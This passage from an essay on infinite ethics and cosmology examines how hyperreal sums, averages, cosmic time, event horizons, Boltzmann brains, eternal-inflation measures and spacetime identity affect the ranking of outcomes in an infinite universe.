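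Ord proposes dividing each total by the volume of the region at r = 1, which gives ρω³ for both shapes. However, a benefit of 7 units at one place then raises the total by 7/8 with cubes and by about 1.67 with spheres. The choice of shape can also still change a ranking. For example, suppose an agent can save only one of two endless rows of equally happy planets that start at the origin. One row runs along an axis of the cube, with a planet every light-year, and the other runs along a diagonal towards a corner, with a planet every 1.5 light-years. With spheres, the axis row is worth ω and the diagonal row about 0.67ω. With cubes, the diagonal row is worth about 1.15ω and ranks higher, because a cube reaches √3 times as far towards its corners as towards its faces.

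The choice of origin matters too. Schmied argues that this is unavoidable if we reject ∞ + 1 = ∞, because changing the origin amounts to rearranging infinitely many places, and the Pareto principle conflicts with indifference to all such rearrangements. In some worlds even a small shift produces the conflict. On an endless line where place n has value n, moving everything one place along lowers the value at every place by 1. By the Pareto principle for places, the shifted world is worse, although only its position has changed.

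Ord acknowledges that the method needs a privileged origin, which physical space is widely thought to lack. He does not work through the other problems that relativity raises, and concludes that the theory needs much more development before it can apply to a physically realistic universe.

In the Erid case, the hyperreal totals depend on how the observer is moving. For an observer at rest relative to the undisturbed planet, the total is ω for that planet and about 0.47ω for the drifting one, so the visit seems to destroy an infinite amount of value. For an observer moving with the drifting planet, the totals are swapped.

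Adding up value over space first and then over time does not help. If a universe contains ω units of value at each moment, the natural total over all time is ω². But the sum 1 + 3 + 5 + … also equals ω², since its running totals are 1, 4, 9, …. A universe with 1 unit at the first moment, 3 at the second and so on would then be equally good, although it contains infinitely less value at every moment. Ord suggests letting one region grow in space and time together, but this again requires choosing the region's shape.

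### One life in an infinite population

The child's rescue is an easy case for hyperreal totals. If everyone else has a life worth 50, the total is 50ω − 40 without the rescue and 50ω with it. The difference is 40 for every ultrafilter, origin, shape and frame, because any growing region that eventually covers all of spacetime contains the child's life from some stage on.

The table extends the case to larger losses. Everyone starts with 50, and those affected lose 40 each.

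| Who loses 40 | Long-run average | Hyperreal total |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 50 | 50ω |
| One person | 50 | 50ω − 40 |
| Persons 1, 4, 9, 16, … | 50 | 50ω − 40√ω (with √ω rounded down) |
| Every second person | 30 | 50ω − 20ω (to within 20) |

Ord compares the ordinary total to an overexposed photograph and the average to a dark filter, which reveals large differences but hides small ones. Dividing the hyperreal total by ω gives a finer average. If one person loses 40, this average is 50 − 40/ω, which is infinitesimally less than 50, while the usual average rounds to exactly 50.

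The average handles changes in people's positions better than the hyperreal total does. Suppose people live along an endless road that starts at the origin, one every 3 light-years, each with well-being 1. If they move closer together, to one every 2 light-years, and each person's well-being drops to 0.9, the average falls from 1 to 0.9, but the hyperreal total rises from about 0.33ω to 0.45ω even though everyone is worse off. Another reader of Schmied's post considers this the hyperreal method's biggest problem, and would use hyperreals only to evaluate the effects of actions.

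One could combine the two approaches by ranking outcomes by their averages and using the Sum Order when the averages are equal. This ranks rescuing the child above not doing so, and every fifth person dying above every second person dying. But it violates continuity, and it has the same difficulties as averages do with reference frames and with averages that never settle. It also leaves some outcomes unranked. If an agent can help either of two endless rows of planets in a universe full of others, the averages are equal, and the Sum Order does not compare the outcomes because infinitely many people do better in each than in the other.

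## What an expanding universe does to the sum

Many of the disputed rankings depend on choices that flat, empty spacetime leaves open, such as which state of rest to use or where to start counting. Our universe contains matter that moves with the expansion of space, which makes some of these choices more natural than others. The expansion also limits what anyone can affect, and in some cases it makes the sum depend permanently on where one stops counting.

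### A natural time

Cosmic time, the time shown by clocks that move with the expansion, is now about 13.8 billion years. Measurements of the microwave background show that the Sun moves at about 370 kilometres per second relative to such clocks. An observer who treats the Sun as being at rest can therefore choose a "now" in a galaxy as far away as Andromeda that is up to 3,000 years earlier or later than the present defined by cosmic time.

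Cosmic time gives the two passing ships a single running total. After 30 minutes, the total is +900 if the ship with the euphoria implant moves with the expansion and −900 if the other ship does. It is zero if the ships move relative to the expansion at equal speeds in opposite directions.

Wilkinson's point that no experiment can detect absolute rest still holds, because observers can use the microwave background only to measure their velocity relative to the radiation, much as a sailor can measure a boat's speed through the water. As with discounting by cosmic date, observers can still agree on a ranking, but that ranking depends on how matter happens to move.

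The planet Erid illustrates the cost. In expanding space, a drifting planet loses momentum in proportion to 1/a and gradually comes to rest relative to the galaxies around it. Let H be the expansion rate, the fraction by which distances grow per unit of time. If H is constant and the planet starts with a time-dilation factor of γ, its clocks fall behind cosmic time by a total of

(1/H) ln((1 + γ)/2).

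At 80 per cent of the speed of light, γ is 5/3, and with the far-future value of 1/H, about 17.3 billion years, the lag is about 5 billion years. Suppose the undisturbed planet moves with the expansion. By any late cosmic date, it has had about 5 billion more years of life than the drifting one. All observers therefore agree that the visit makes the outcome worse, although every Eridian lives equally well either way. If the surrounding galaxies had moved with the drifting planet instead, all observers would agree that the visit makes the outcome better.

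Defining cosmic time in a universe with clumps of matter requires a decision about how to smooth them out. The cosmological time function avoids this by assigning to each event the longest proper time that any traveller could have recorded between the beginning of the universe and that event. In a perfectly smooth universe this equals cosmic time, because moving relative to the expansion only slows a traveller's clock. It is still exact in a clumpy universe, where gravity also slows clocks. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) gives the speed needed to escape the Milky Way from here as about 0.2 per cent of the speed of light, which implies that clocks here run slow by about two parts in a million compared with clocks outside the galaxy. A clock that spent most of history in emptier space and arrived on Earth today could therefore show some 25,000 years more than one that had always been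 here.

The cosmological time function is useful only if this longest time is finite. Guth's *Eternal inflation and its implications* describes a theorem that, under plausible assumptions, if a region has always expanded on average, not every path into its past can extend back forever. But Guth notes that the theorem doesn't set an upper limit on the length of all such paths. If some of them have no beginning, the function is infinite and cannot be used to order events.

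Both kinds of time also become harder to determine as the universe empties. De Sitter space looks the same to every freely falling observer, so its geometry does not favour any of them. Ord estimates that in about 1.4 trillion years the microwave background will have cooled to roughly 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation that the horizon gives off. A cosmic standard of rest will then depend on where matter used to be.

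### What anyone can still affect

Comoving distance, like comoving volume, leaves out the expansion of space. Light sent at time t₀ covers a comoving distance of

∫ c dt / a(t)

from t₀ to the end of time. *On horizons and the cosmic landscape* gives the resulting test: there is an event horizon, a limit to what light can ever reach, exactly when this integral is finite. In a flat universe that contained only matter, a(t) would grow as t^{2/3}, and light would eventually reach every galaxy. With constant dark energy, a(t) grows exponentially and the integral converges.

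Ord calculates that light leaving Earth today can reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. The sphere within that distance contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. About three galaxies pass out of reach every year. According to Davis, most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, are already out of reach. *Future and Origin of our Universe* notes that we cannot send their inhabitants a message. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group will remain within reach of one another.

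The matter within reach is finite, but the spacetime volume is not. If a(t) grows as e^{Ht}, the light cone of an event at time 0 has a radius of

c(e^{Ht} − 1)/H

at time t. Its volume therefore grows roughly as e^{3Ht}, and adding this up over all later times gives infinity. Meanwhile the density of matter falls as e^{−3Ht}. Wilkinson suggests that our causal future may have only a finite volume. With constant dark energy this is true of comoving volume, which determines how many galaxies an agent can reach, but false of the four-dimensional volume that appears in an integral of value density.

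The horizon's temperature is an obstacle to Dyson's plan for infinitely many years of experience on a finite supply of energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes energy proportional to the temperature. At 10⁻³⁰ degrees, this is about 10⁻⁵³ joules. Turning all the matter within reach into usable energy would allow roughly 3 × 10¹²² erasures. Minds can therefore have only finitely many experiences, unless they can run without erasing anything or draw energy from dark energy.

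An agent with such limits can still compare two outcomes by adding up the differences between them, because the outcomes don't differ beyond the horizon. Tarsney and Wilkinson observe that almost all theories of infinite value allow this.

### Life from random fluctuations

The remaining infinite volume may not stay lifeless. On the usual estimate, radiation at temperature T can by chance assemble an object of energy E with a probability proportional to

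e^{−E/kT}

where k is Boltzmann's constant. For an object with a mass of one kilogram, slightly less than a human brain, the exponent is about −3 × 10⁶⁹. But if the chance per unit of spacetime volume never falls to zero, an infinite volume should contain infinitely many such objects. Physicists call brains that form in this way Boltzmann brains. They would have a moment of experience, perhaps with false memories of a life on Earth, and then fall apart.

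If such experiences can be good or bad, every agent's causal future contains infinite amounts of both, and the total is ∞ − ∞ again. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that at least some versions of the standard cosmological model have this consequence.

Kimberly Boddy, Sean Carroll and Jason Pollack deny that anything would fluctuate. In their view, empty de Sitter space settles into a quantum state that does not change. The formula gives the chance that a measuring device would register an object, but empty space contains no such device, so no brain ever forms. This argument relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. It could fail if the region inside a horizon has only finitely many possible states, because the region would then eventually return close to earlier states.

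A second objection appeals to our own evidence. In *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, Dorr and Arntzenius (2016) discuss Boltzmann's picture of a finite stock of particles that interact forever. Every possible observation occurs at some point in this picture, so it is consistent with everything we have seen, but the vast majority of observations in it are nothing like ours. Dorr and Arntzenius argue that if this does not count against the theory, observations can never favour one theory over another when both imply that every possible observation occurs somewhere. By the same reasoning, our orderly surroundings count against a future full of Boltzmann brains.

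*Against Self-Location* (2024) disputes one basis for such arguments by denying that rationality requires people to divide their confidence equally among all the observers they might be. It concludes that some reasoning about Boltzmann brains may therefore fail. In any case, the argument from our evidence gives a reason to doubt some theory that implies the brains, possibly the theory that dark energy stays constant forever, but it does not explain what would prevent them from forming.

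Empty space could also decay into a different state before many brains form. Slow decay would not make the number of brains finite, because the volume of space doubles about every 4 billion years and the part that had not decayed would keep growing. *Physical Theories, Eternal Inflation, and Quantum Universe* (2011) reports that, with a simple cutoff in time, avoiding the problem would require our universe to decay within about 20 billion years. It treats this as a reason to doubt the cutoff, since nothing else suggests that decay would come so soon.

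Even if Boltzmann brains exist, they may not affect what an agent should do. Tarsney and Wilkinson describe a principle for choices under uncertainty that multiplies each possible amount of value at each location by the change in its probability, and adds up the results. If an act leaves the chances of later fluctuations unchanged, their terms are all zero. If it changes those chances slightly, the sum converges only if the changes shrink faster than e^{−3Ht}, since volume grows as e^{3Ht}.

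### Is dark energy constant?

Much of this depends on w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. Constant dark energy has w = −1. The table shows what would follow if w settled at a different value in the far future. The entries about fluctuations use the thermal estimate.

| Long-run value of w | Galaxies within reach | Prospects for infinite value |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | Finitely many | Expansion tears everything apart after a finite time |
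| −1 | About 20 billion | Fluctuations continue forever |
| Between −1 and −⅓ | Finitely many | The horizon cools towards absolute zero, and fluctuations die out |
| Above −⅓ | No limit | Ord thinks that Dyson's plan might work |

A small departure of w from −1 would be enough to make the expected number of Boltzmann brains finite. If w settled at −0.9, for example, the temperature of the horizon would fall as 1/t, so the probability of a fluctuation would shrink exponentially with time while the volume grew only as a power of t.

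The evidence that dark energy is not constant comes from combining the galaxy map made by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) with observations of supernovae (exploding stars) and the microwave background. *The Cosmological Parameters (2025)* (2026) reports the original result as 4.2 standard deviations from constant dark energy, or 3.1 without the supernovae. Chance alone would produce a deviation of at least 4.2 standard deviations about once in 37,000 trials, and one of at least two standard deviations about once in 22.

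Recalibrated supernova data have since weakened the case. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) gives a deviation of 3.2 to 3.4 and still describes the evidence as convincing. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO, CMB*, tried five formulas for how w might change and three supernova samples, and found deviations from 2.1 to 3.7.

Efstathiou (2026), in *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations*, sees no compelling case that dark energy is changing. Using only DESI and supernova data, Efstathiou found that evolving dark energy was preferred by 1.6 standard deviations with the largest new supernova sample and by 2.0 with a smaller one. Leaving out the nearest supernovae in the smaller sample, which came mostly from a different survey, reduced the preference to 0.25. These figures are not directly comparable with the higher ones,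 which also include data from the microwave background. But Efstathiou argues that small errors in analysing those data could also look like evolving dark energy. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) finds a preference for evolving dark energy whichever microwave-background data are combined with DESI, which makes an error in a single experiment a less likely explanation. More supernovae from the Rubin Observatory and the final DESI data should help settle the matter.

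Even a confirmed change would not reveal the far future. The original fit to all three kinds of data has

w = −0.75 − 0.86(1 − a)

with a = 1 today. Taken literally, w passes −⅓ once distances have grown by about half, and nothing then limits how many galaxies light can reach. But cosmologists chose this formula because it describes the past conveniently, and they have no theory that says it will hold for billions of years to come.

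### Is space infinite?

Guth quotes measurements from 2004 that found space to be flat to within about 2 per cent. The final analysis from the Planck satellite, combined with galaxy surveys, gave a curvature parameter of 0.001 ± 0.002, where zero means flat and a negative value means space closes on itself like the surface of a sphere. Ord treats the curvature as zero, and Efstathiou's test of dark energy also assumes flat space.

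The measurements leave room for a finite universe. If the curvature parameter were −0.003, two standard deviations below the Planck value, space would have a finite volume, about 850 times that of the observable universe. It would contain finitely many galaxies, each able to support finitely many lives, so the total over all ordinary lives would be finite. Whether such a total exists could therefore depend on the sign of a quantity that astronomers cannot distinguish from zero. Better instruments may not reveal the sign, because inflation, the burst of rapid expansion that most cosmologists think preceded the hot early universe, would have driven the curvature exponentially close to zero.

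### Why the cutoff never stops mattering

One way to evaluate a sum with infinitely many terms is to add the terms up to a cutoff and then move the cutoff further out. This works well if events near the cutoff contribute a shrinking share of the total, but in an exponentially expanding universe they may not. If valuable events occur at a rate proportional to the volume, the number of them before time T is proportional to e^{3HT}. Each Hubble time (1/H) multiplies this number by e³, or about 20, so about 95 per cent of all events before any cutoff occur in the last Hubble time.

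Suppose each event in the northern half of the sky is worth +1 and each event in the southern half is worth −1. If counting stops everywhere at the same cosmic time, the average is zero. If it stops a Hubble time earlier in the south, the count includes about 20 good events for every bad one, and the average is about 0.9 however late the cutoff is. In flat spacetime with a constant density of events, the same delay would matter less and less as the cutoff moved later. This is why Pivato's average in *Population ethics in an infinite universe* requires subexponential growth. Wilkinson's rule depends on a lasting lead, but here each new Hubble time adds 19 times as much as all earlier history and could overturn any lead.

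The number of ordinary civilisations does not grow as fast as the volume of space, because the expansion dilutes the matter they need. The number of Boltzmann brains would grow as fast as the volume if they exist, and so would the number of new universes that many theories of inflation predict.

### Eternal inflation and the youngness paradox

In these theories, the energy that drives inflation is unstable. Wherever it decays, inflation stops and a pocket universe such as ours begins. But the rest of space grows faster than it decays, so some of it is always inflating. In Guth's simplified version, an inflating region triples in size at each step, and a third of it then decays into a pocket universe. This leaves two inflating regions as large as the original one, so successive steps produce 1, 2, 4, 8, … pocket universes. Of the 1,023 that exist after ten steps, 512 formed in the last step.

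Cosmologists want to know what fraction of these pocket universes resemble ours, but that fraction is infinity divided by infinity. The measure problem is to find a rule, called a measure, that gives such fractions definite values. Even counting the pockets in the order they form, which seems natural, can give more than one answer. No pocket forms in the causal future of another, so observers in relative motion can disagree about which formed first. When the number of pockets grows exponentially, their different orders can give different fractions even in the limit of infinitely many pockets.

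One apparent solution, the proper-time cutoff, starts from a slice of space before any pocket has formed, follows clocks forward, and stops them all at the same reading. The number of pockets grows by a factor of about e^{10³⁷} every second, so universes that have just begun vastly outnumber older ones. Guth calls this the youngness paradox. If a civilisation needs some minimum time to reach our level, universes old enough to contain one that is a second ahead of us are rarer by that same factor. Under this cutoff, we should therefore be almost certain that no civilisation in the visible universe is even a second ahead of us.

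Guth takes this as a sign that the measure is wrong. *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011) gives a more direct test, from the physicist Max Tegmark. Under this measure, the probability of finding a microwave background colder than 3 degrees above absolute zero, as ours is, would be about 1 in 10^{10⁵⁶}.

A sum of value with the same cutoff would amount to extreme discounting. Let the number of pockets formed by time t grow as e^{λt}. A life that begins when its pocket has age s falls before the cutoff T only if the pocket formed before T − s. The number of such pockets is smaller by a factor of e^{−λs}, and this factor is the same for every T. Lives at age s therefore receive the weight

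e^{−λs}.

With λ at about 10³⁷ per second, a life counts for practically nothing compared with one that begins a second earlier in its universe's history. If the earliest possible lives were slightly bad and all later ones were wonderful, the sum would be negative.

### Other measures as weights for value

The scale-factor cutoff stops the count in each region once space there has expanded by a given factor. According to *Inflationary paradigm after Planck 2013* (2013), it differs from the proper-time cutoff only in the choice of time variable. Under this cutoff, the number of pockets grows by a factor of about 20 each time distances grow by a factor of e. In a smoothly expanding pocket, a life's weight is therefore roughly proportional to 1/a³, where a is the scale factor. Over the next century, the weight falls by about two parts in 100 million, which is too little to affect any human decision.

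The discount is large over the very long run. When distances have doubled, a life counts for an eighth as much as one today. Ord expects that the greatest number of lives could be lived after galaxy groups become isolated, about 150 billion years from now, when distances will have grown by a factor of about 2,750. Those lives would count for less than one twenty-billionth as much as ours. The weight of a life in a galaxy also depends on whether we use the local expansion or the average over a larger region, because a galaxy does not expand with the space around it.

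A cutoff like this can also make a benefit look like a loss. Suppose that people in every pocket go to sleep in pairs. One wakes after a minute, and the other wakes after distances have grown by a factor of e. On waking, each short sleeper loses one unit of happiness and each long sleeper gains two. Everyone eventually wakes, so every pair gains one unit overall. But before any late cutoff, only about one long sleeper has woken for every 20 short sleepers, so the sum changes by −20 + 2 = −18 for each group of that size. The case adapts the Guth–Vanchurin paradox, a puzzle about probability.

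*Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (2010) places the scale-factor cutoff within a family of time variables. Variables on one side of it lead to the youngness paradox, while those on the other side imply that most life exists in cold, empty space, as Boltzmann brains would. According to the paper, a pessimist could regard this sensitivity as a sign that the whole approach is unphysical. *Inflationary Cosmology after Planck 2013* (2014) describes another repair, the stationary measure, which adjusts for different processes reaching steady growth at different times. In a sum of value, it would remove the penalty on value that occurs later in a pocket's history, but someone would have to decide which lives result from the same kind of process.

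Causal-patch measures avoid a cutoff in time by counting only what lies inside the horizon of a single worldline. With constant dark energy, this region keeps a fixed radius of about 17.3 billion light-years while other galaxies leave it. Boltzmann brains then accumulate only in proportion to time, so the decay of empty space could keep their expected number tiny even if that decay took trillions of years. *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* argues that a closely related measure still has a severe Boltzmann-brain problem under one theory of how the universe began.

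Counting only the value inside one causal patch often gives a finite total, and rescuing one person changes that total by a definite amount. But the total depends on whose worldline defines the patch. Suppose that settlers from Earth reach a distant galaxy that later crosses our horizon. In our sum, their lives count until the crossing and then stop counting, although they notice nothing. For people who live in that galaxy, Earth drops out of the sum instead. Anyone can calculate the total for any given worldline, but the resulting ranking is relative to that worldline and so isn't impartial.

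### What a measure is for

Dorr and Arntzenius use an example to explain why cosmologists need measures. Suppose you and 20 friends book all 21 rooms of a hotel. You remember that either all but one of the rooms are red or only one is, and you think these are equally likely. If your randomly chosen room turns out to be red, you should favour the first possibility by 20 to 1, because your evidence is that you yourself are in a red room. Learning only that someone is in a red room would not change the odds, since that is true either way.

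If infinitely many rooms were red and infinitely many were not, the proportion of red rooms would be undefined until we chose a measure. Dorr and Arntzenius develop a framework for evidence about one's own place in the world that also covers infinite populations, and argue that it makes sense of how cosmologists reason. In this framework, some starting assumptions are more reasonable than others, and simplicity can count in an assumption's favour.

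None of this makes a measure suitable for weighing lives. The proper-time cutoff fails because it makes wrong predictions about what we see, and the scale-factor cutoff remains viable because its bias is too small to detect. No observation could show that a life in an older universe matters less, so a measure for value would have to be justified on ethical grounds.

One ethical theory does connect these measures to the value of outcomes. Some philosophers and economists rank outcomes by how well off a person could expect to be without knowing which person they were. In an infinite universe, calculating that expectation requires a measure, and the result is an average of well-being weighted by that measure. Someone who took this approach with the scale-factor cutoff would have to discount the far future as the cutoff does. Their ranking would also be insensitive to a single rescue, because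 it compares averages.

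## Whether value is located at points of spacetime

Every sum and average so far starts with an amount of value at a particular place, at a particular time or in a particular life. Some goods don't fit this picture well because they depend on several events. Gravity adds another difficulty. An act that moves matter also changes distances and durations, so it can be unclear which place in one outcome is the same as a given place in another.

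### Goods that depend on several events

Suppose an engineer wants her probe to reach another star, and it arrives 50 years after her death. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, the arrival is good for her, but it is unclear where in spacetime that good is located. It could be at her desk, where she had the wish, or at the star, where the wish came true. A feeling of satisfaction would have had a location, but she died before she could feel any.

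The shape of a life raises a similar problem. If well-being in four successive decades is 2, 4, 6 and 8 in one life, and 8, 6, 4 and 2 in another, both lives add up to 20, but many people would prefer the first. A value density can capture part of this preference if it includes the rate at which well-being u is rising:

v = u + k du/dτ.

Over a lifetime, the second term adds k times the difference between the final and initial levels. With k = ½, the rising life scores 23 and the falling one 17. But if a late success makes an early hardship worthwhile, the value depends on two moments decades apart, and the rate of change at either moment doesn't capture that.

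Relativity allows for such goods. Giddings, Marolf and Hartle, in *Observables in effective gravity*, construct quantities from pairs of events:

∫ d⁴x √−g ∫ d⁴y √−g f(φ(x), φ(y))

where φ is a field and f depends on its values at both events. All observers get the same result. Their paper is about physics, but f could equally represent the value of a wish at x that comes true at y. The resulting total would be invariant but not additive over regions. If events on Earth are worth 3, events at the star are worth 5 and the fulfilled wish is worth 2, the two regions together are worth 10 instead of 8.

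Other views attach value to large structures, such as the history of a civilisation or the variety of its art. If two planets have ten kinds of music each and share four, a person who values variety counts 16 kinds. In an infinite universe, valuing variety leads back to paralysis. Wilkinson notes that current physics predicts infinitely many instances of every physically possible event. Every possible kind of music would then already exist somewhere, and no composer could add a new one.

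### Averages and distant strangers

Under average utilitarianism, well-being has a location, but the amount a life contributes to the world's value does not, because it depends on everyone else. In *Average utilitarianism is non-local*, Yair Halberstadt considers this a decisive objection to the theory.

One reader replied that every theory that judges acts by their consequences is non-local, because consequences can be far away. Another pointed out that consequences at least lie within the agent's future light cone, whereas the average includes people the agent could never affect.

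A third reader suggested averaging only over the agent's future light cone, but different agents have different light cones. Suppose two distant agents could each arrange for the same colony to be founded on a planet between them, where people would have well-being 6. If the average is 5 in one agent's light cone and 7 in the other's, the colony raises the first average and lowers the second. The agents would disagree about whether the colony is good, even if they knew the same facts.

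Restricting the average to the future at least excludes the ancient Egyptians, whose well-being seems irrelevant to whether anyone should have a child today. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) examine another view meant to avoid this "Egyptology objection". It averages well-being within each generation and then adds up the averages. They argue that this view still makes the value of a new life depend on irrelevant people, and that it can favour an outcome in which everyone is worse off.

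For example, suppose the first generation has two people, with well-being 10 and 2, and the second has one person, with well-being 2. The averages are 6 and 2, and their sum is 8. If everyone were worse off by 1 and the worse-off person in the first generation were born a generation later, the averages would be 9 and 1, and their sum would rise to 10. The view also requires a shared "now" to determine which generation people on distant planets belong to.

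### Lives that cross a boundary

Defenders of summing can assign value to extended regions or whole lives instead of points. Even a simple pleasure has to be assigned to a region, since a brain's happiness is not the sum of the happiness of its atoms. For a human brain, the difference between a region and a point is tiny, because light crosses the brain in about half a nanosecond. But a thought that involved every part of a mind as large as the Milky Way would last around 100,000 years or more.

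When a region's boundary cuts through a life, a rule has to determine how much of that life counts. If only finitely many people ever live, the choice of rule makes no difference once the region contains all their lives, but in an infinite future it can change how outcomes rank.

Suppose a planet will last forever, and every year of life there is worth 1. In one outcome, one person is born each year and lives for 80 years. In the other, two people are born each year and live for 40 years each.

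| When a life's value counts | Long lives, first 1,000 years | Short lives, first 1,000 years | Lead of short lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at birth | 80,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| All at the midpoint | 76,880 | 78,480 | 1,600 |
| Year by year | 76,840 | 78,440 | 1,600 |
| Once the life is complete | 73,680 | 76,880 | 3,200 |

These leads never change. Under expansionism, the two outcomes are therefore equally good if value counts at birth, and the one with short lives is better under the other three rules. Wilkinson allows a life's value to be located at its birth or its midpoint and says that the argument doesn't depend on the choice, but the ranking of these two outcomes does depend on it.

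Someone who values pleasant experiences has a reason to count year by year, because each experience happens at a particular time, but someone who values only whole lives has no such reason to prefer one row of the table. Averages per life do not depend on how one treats the boundary, but they are higher for the long lives, at 80 compared with 40.

Lives can also overlap. *Population ethics in an infinite universe* allows for this in cases where one person divides into two. If the person divides at age 30 and both successors live to 80, adding up two complete lives gives 160 years, while adding up the years at each place gives 130.

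### The same place in two outcomes

To compare outcomes point by point, Wilkinson has to match the points in one with the points in the other. The outcomes share a past, so one can identify a later point by its distances from past events. The point one metre in front of an agent, one second after a decision, is then the same point whatever the agent decides.

This method can fail when an act changes the geometry. Suppose surveyors define a spot as 5 kilometres from each of two lighthouses that stand 9.9 kilometres apart. If someone then builds a hill that lengthens the shortest path between them to 10.2 kilometres, no spot is 5 kilometres from both. Wilkinson accepts that, in curved spacetime, a point in one outcome may correspond to several points in the other, or to none.

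The hole argument challenges the reply that each point has its own identity, whatever happens there. *The Hole Argument* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1999) explains that general relativity describes a collection of events with matter and a metric spread over it. If a galaxy passes through event E, we can shift the matter and the metric together within a limited region, the "hole", so that the galaxy misses E while everything outside the hole stays the same. The new description still satisfies Einstein's equations. It also has the same distances, durations and meetings between objects, so no observation can distinguish it from the old one.

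If E has an identity of its own, these are two different histories, and the laws together with everything outside the hole don't determine which one happens. Most physicists instead treat them as two descriptions of one history, a view called Leibniz equivalence. Einstein devised the argument in 1913 and at first used it to reject the kind of theory he completed two years later. He then concluded that the physical content of a theory lies in coincidences, such as the meeting of two particles.

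The hole argument affects the Pareto principle for places. Suppose again that place n on an endless line has value n, and that everything moves one place along. If matter and distances move too, Leibniz equivalence implies that the result is the same world, and a world cannot be worse than itself. The principle therefore only makes sense for outcomes whose places can be matched through something the outcomes share, such as a common past.

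The philosopher Tim Maudlin answers the hole argument differently. He holds that an event could not have had distances and durations other than those it has. If he is right, then when an act changes the geometry of a region, no event there can be matched with one that would have occurred without the act. Others rely on counterparts, which are points in different possible worlds that correspond without being identical. Wilkinson's method works with either identity or counterparts.

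Wilkinson avoids most of the problem by comparing whole regions. The count starts at an event in the shared past and extends to a given proper time, so it doesn't matter where in the region the value lies. Wilkinson assigns zero to a point with no match and adds up the values if there are several matches. But if two points have the same match, this would count the match's value twice. It is safer to add up the value of each outcome separately within the agent's causal future and then subtract one total from the other. Events outside that future cancel, because the act changes neither their value nor the proper time to them. The proper time stays the same because every path a traveller could take to such an event also lies outside the agent's causal future.

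Pivato needs no matching, because he calculates the average for each outcome separately and uses the numbers assigned to people only as labels. He also lets the reference frames depend on how matter and energy are distributed. But he rejects ranking outcomes by value per unit of volume, partly because endless expansion would spread life so thinly that this figure would be zero, however well people lived.

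### Locating events by clocks

Physicists also have to say where something happens without relying on coordinates. Giddings (2025), in *Quantum gravity observables*, shows what goes wrong if they use coordinates alone. If the coordinates shift by a small amount ξ, a quantity O at coordinates x changes by

δO = −ξ^μ ∂_μ O.

In general relativity, such a shift changes only the description, so nothing physically real should change. But O(x) stays the same under every shift only if O has the same value everywhere. "The temperature at x = 3" therefore has no physical meaning until someone specifies what is at x = 3.

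Relational observables solve this by locating a quantity relative to something else, for example as the temperature where a particular clock reads noon. To locate an event in four dimensions, one needs four reference fields Z, which work like a time signal and three radio beacons. The value of O where these fields have the readings y is

O(y) = ∫ d⁴x |∂Z/∂x| δ⁴(Z(x) − y) O(x).

The delta function selects the event with those readings, and the determinant |∂Z/∂x| corrects for how quickly the readings change from one event to the next.

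Giddings does not apply this to value, but one can put a value density v in place of O. Adding up the results over all readings then gives

∫ v(y) d⁴y = ∫ v |∂Z/∂x| d⁴x

which measures value per unit of reading and not per unit of volume. For instance, suppose someone enjoys one unit of happiness per hour for four hours, while a faulty wall clock runs at double speed for the last two. The clock advances by six hours, so adding up by its readings gives 6 instead of 4. To correct this, one multiplies v by √−g/|∂Z/∂x|, which gives the invariant total.

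Relational value is therefore enough to define a sum, as long as the reference fields vary everywhere. *Implication of dressed form of relational observable on von Neumann algebra* (2026) notes that cosmologists already use physical fields as clocks and rods. Suitable fields may be hard to find in a nearly empty far future, but the invariant total does not need them. Giddings and colleagues point out that integrals of this kind are exactly the terms physicists can add to an action, which fits Edgeworth's comparison.

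Quantum theory makes locations less exact. A particle comes with a gravitational field, and Giddings cites a theorem that, in flat space, the field needed to make the particle's description invariant must reach to infinity. Quantities at distant places may therefore not be fully independent. *Diffeomorphism-invariant observables and dynamical frames in gravity* (2022) argues that independence survives if we define locality by reference readings instead of background coordinates. An additive utility function needs some independence of this kind, because each uᵢ must depend only on what happens at i. Approximate independence seems to be enough for ordinary lives, since faint gravitational effects light-years away hardly affect a person's well-being.

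### Black holes and double counting

The interior and exterior of a black hole may not be independent even approximately. *Black Hole Complementarity and ER/EPR* (2025) describes complementarity, the idea that the same information is located either inside the black hole or on a surface just outside its horizon. Quantum theory forbids copying an unknown state, but no observer has access to both versions.

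*What Do Black Holes Teach Us About Wigner's Friend?* (2026) distinguishes two forms of the idea. In the operational form, there is no contradiction as long as no observer can detect one. In the descriptive form, the two accounts describe exactly the same physics. Under both forms, a joint description of what observers see inside and outside would not be meaningful.

None of these physicists draws conclusions about value, but the descriptive form suggests a risk of double counting. Suppose an astronaut enjoys one good hour, worth 1, inside a large black hole. In the exterior account, the same information stays near the horizon and later leaves, thoroughly scrambled, in the radiation that makes the black hole evaporate. If the scrambled version also counted as a good hour, adding the two accounts would give 2 for a single experience. Using only one account avoids this, but the exterior account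 may contain nothing that looks like an astronaut enjoying anything. Anyone adding up value would have to decide whether it belongs to the information or to the form the information takes.

A black hole's interior may also have fewer independent parts than it seems to. Engelhardt, Gesteau and Harlow (2025), in *Observer complementarity for black holes and holography*, explain that the usual approximate theory gives an old black hole far more interior states than the fundamental theory allows. Suppose the interior seemed to contain ten independent on-off switches, which would have 1,024 possible arrangements, but the fundamental theory allowed only 8 arrangements, as many as three switches have. A utility function that assigned a separate amount to each of the ten switches would then treat their settings as independent when they are not.

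This may be impossible to notice in practice. *Approximate locality, black hole complementarity and overlapping qubits* (2026) describes a model in which a black hole's interior and exterior share the same underlying states, but an outside observer with limited computing power cannot reach the interior ones.

### Observers in closed universes

*Quantum mechanics and observers for gravity in a closed universe* (Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao, 2025) reports fairly compelling evidence that a closed universe has only one possible quantum state. The paper does not discuss ethics, but a utility function defined on quantum states would then have to give the same score to a happy closed universe and a miserable one.

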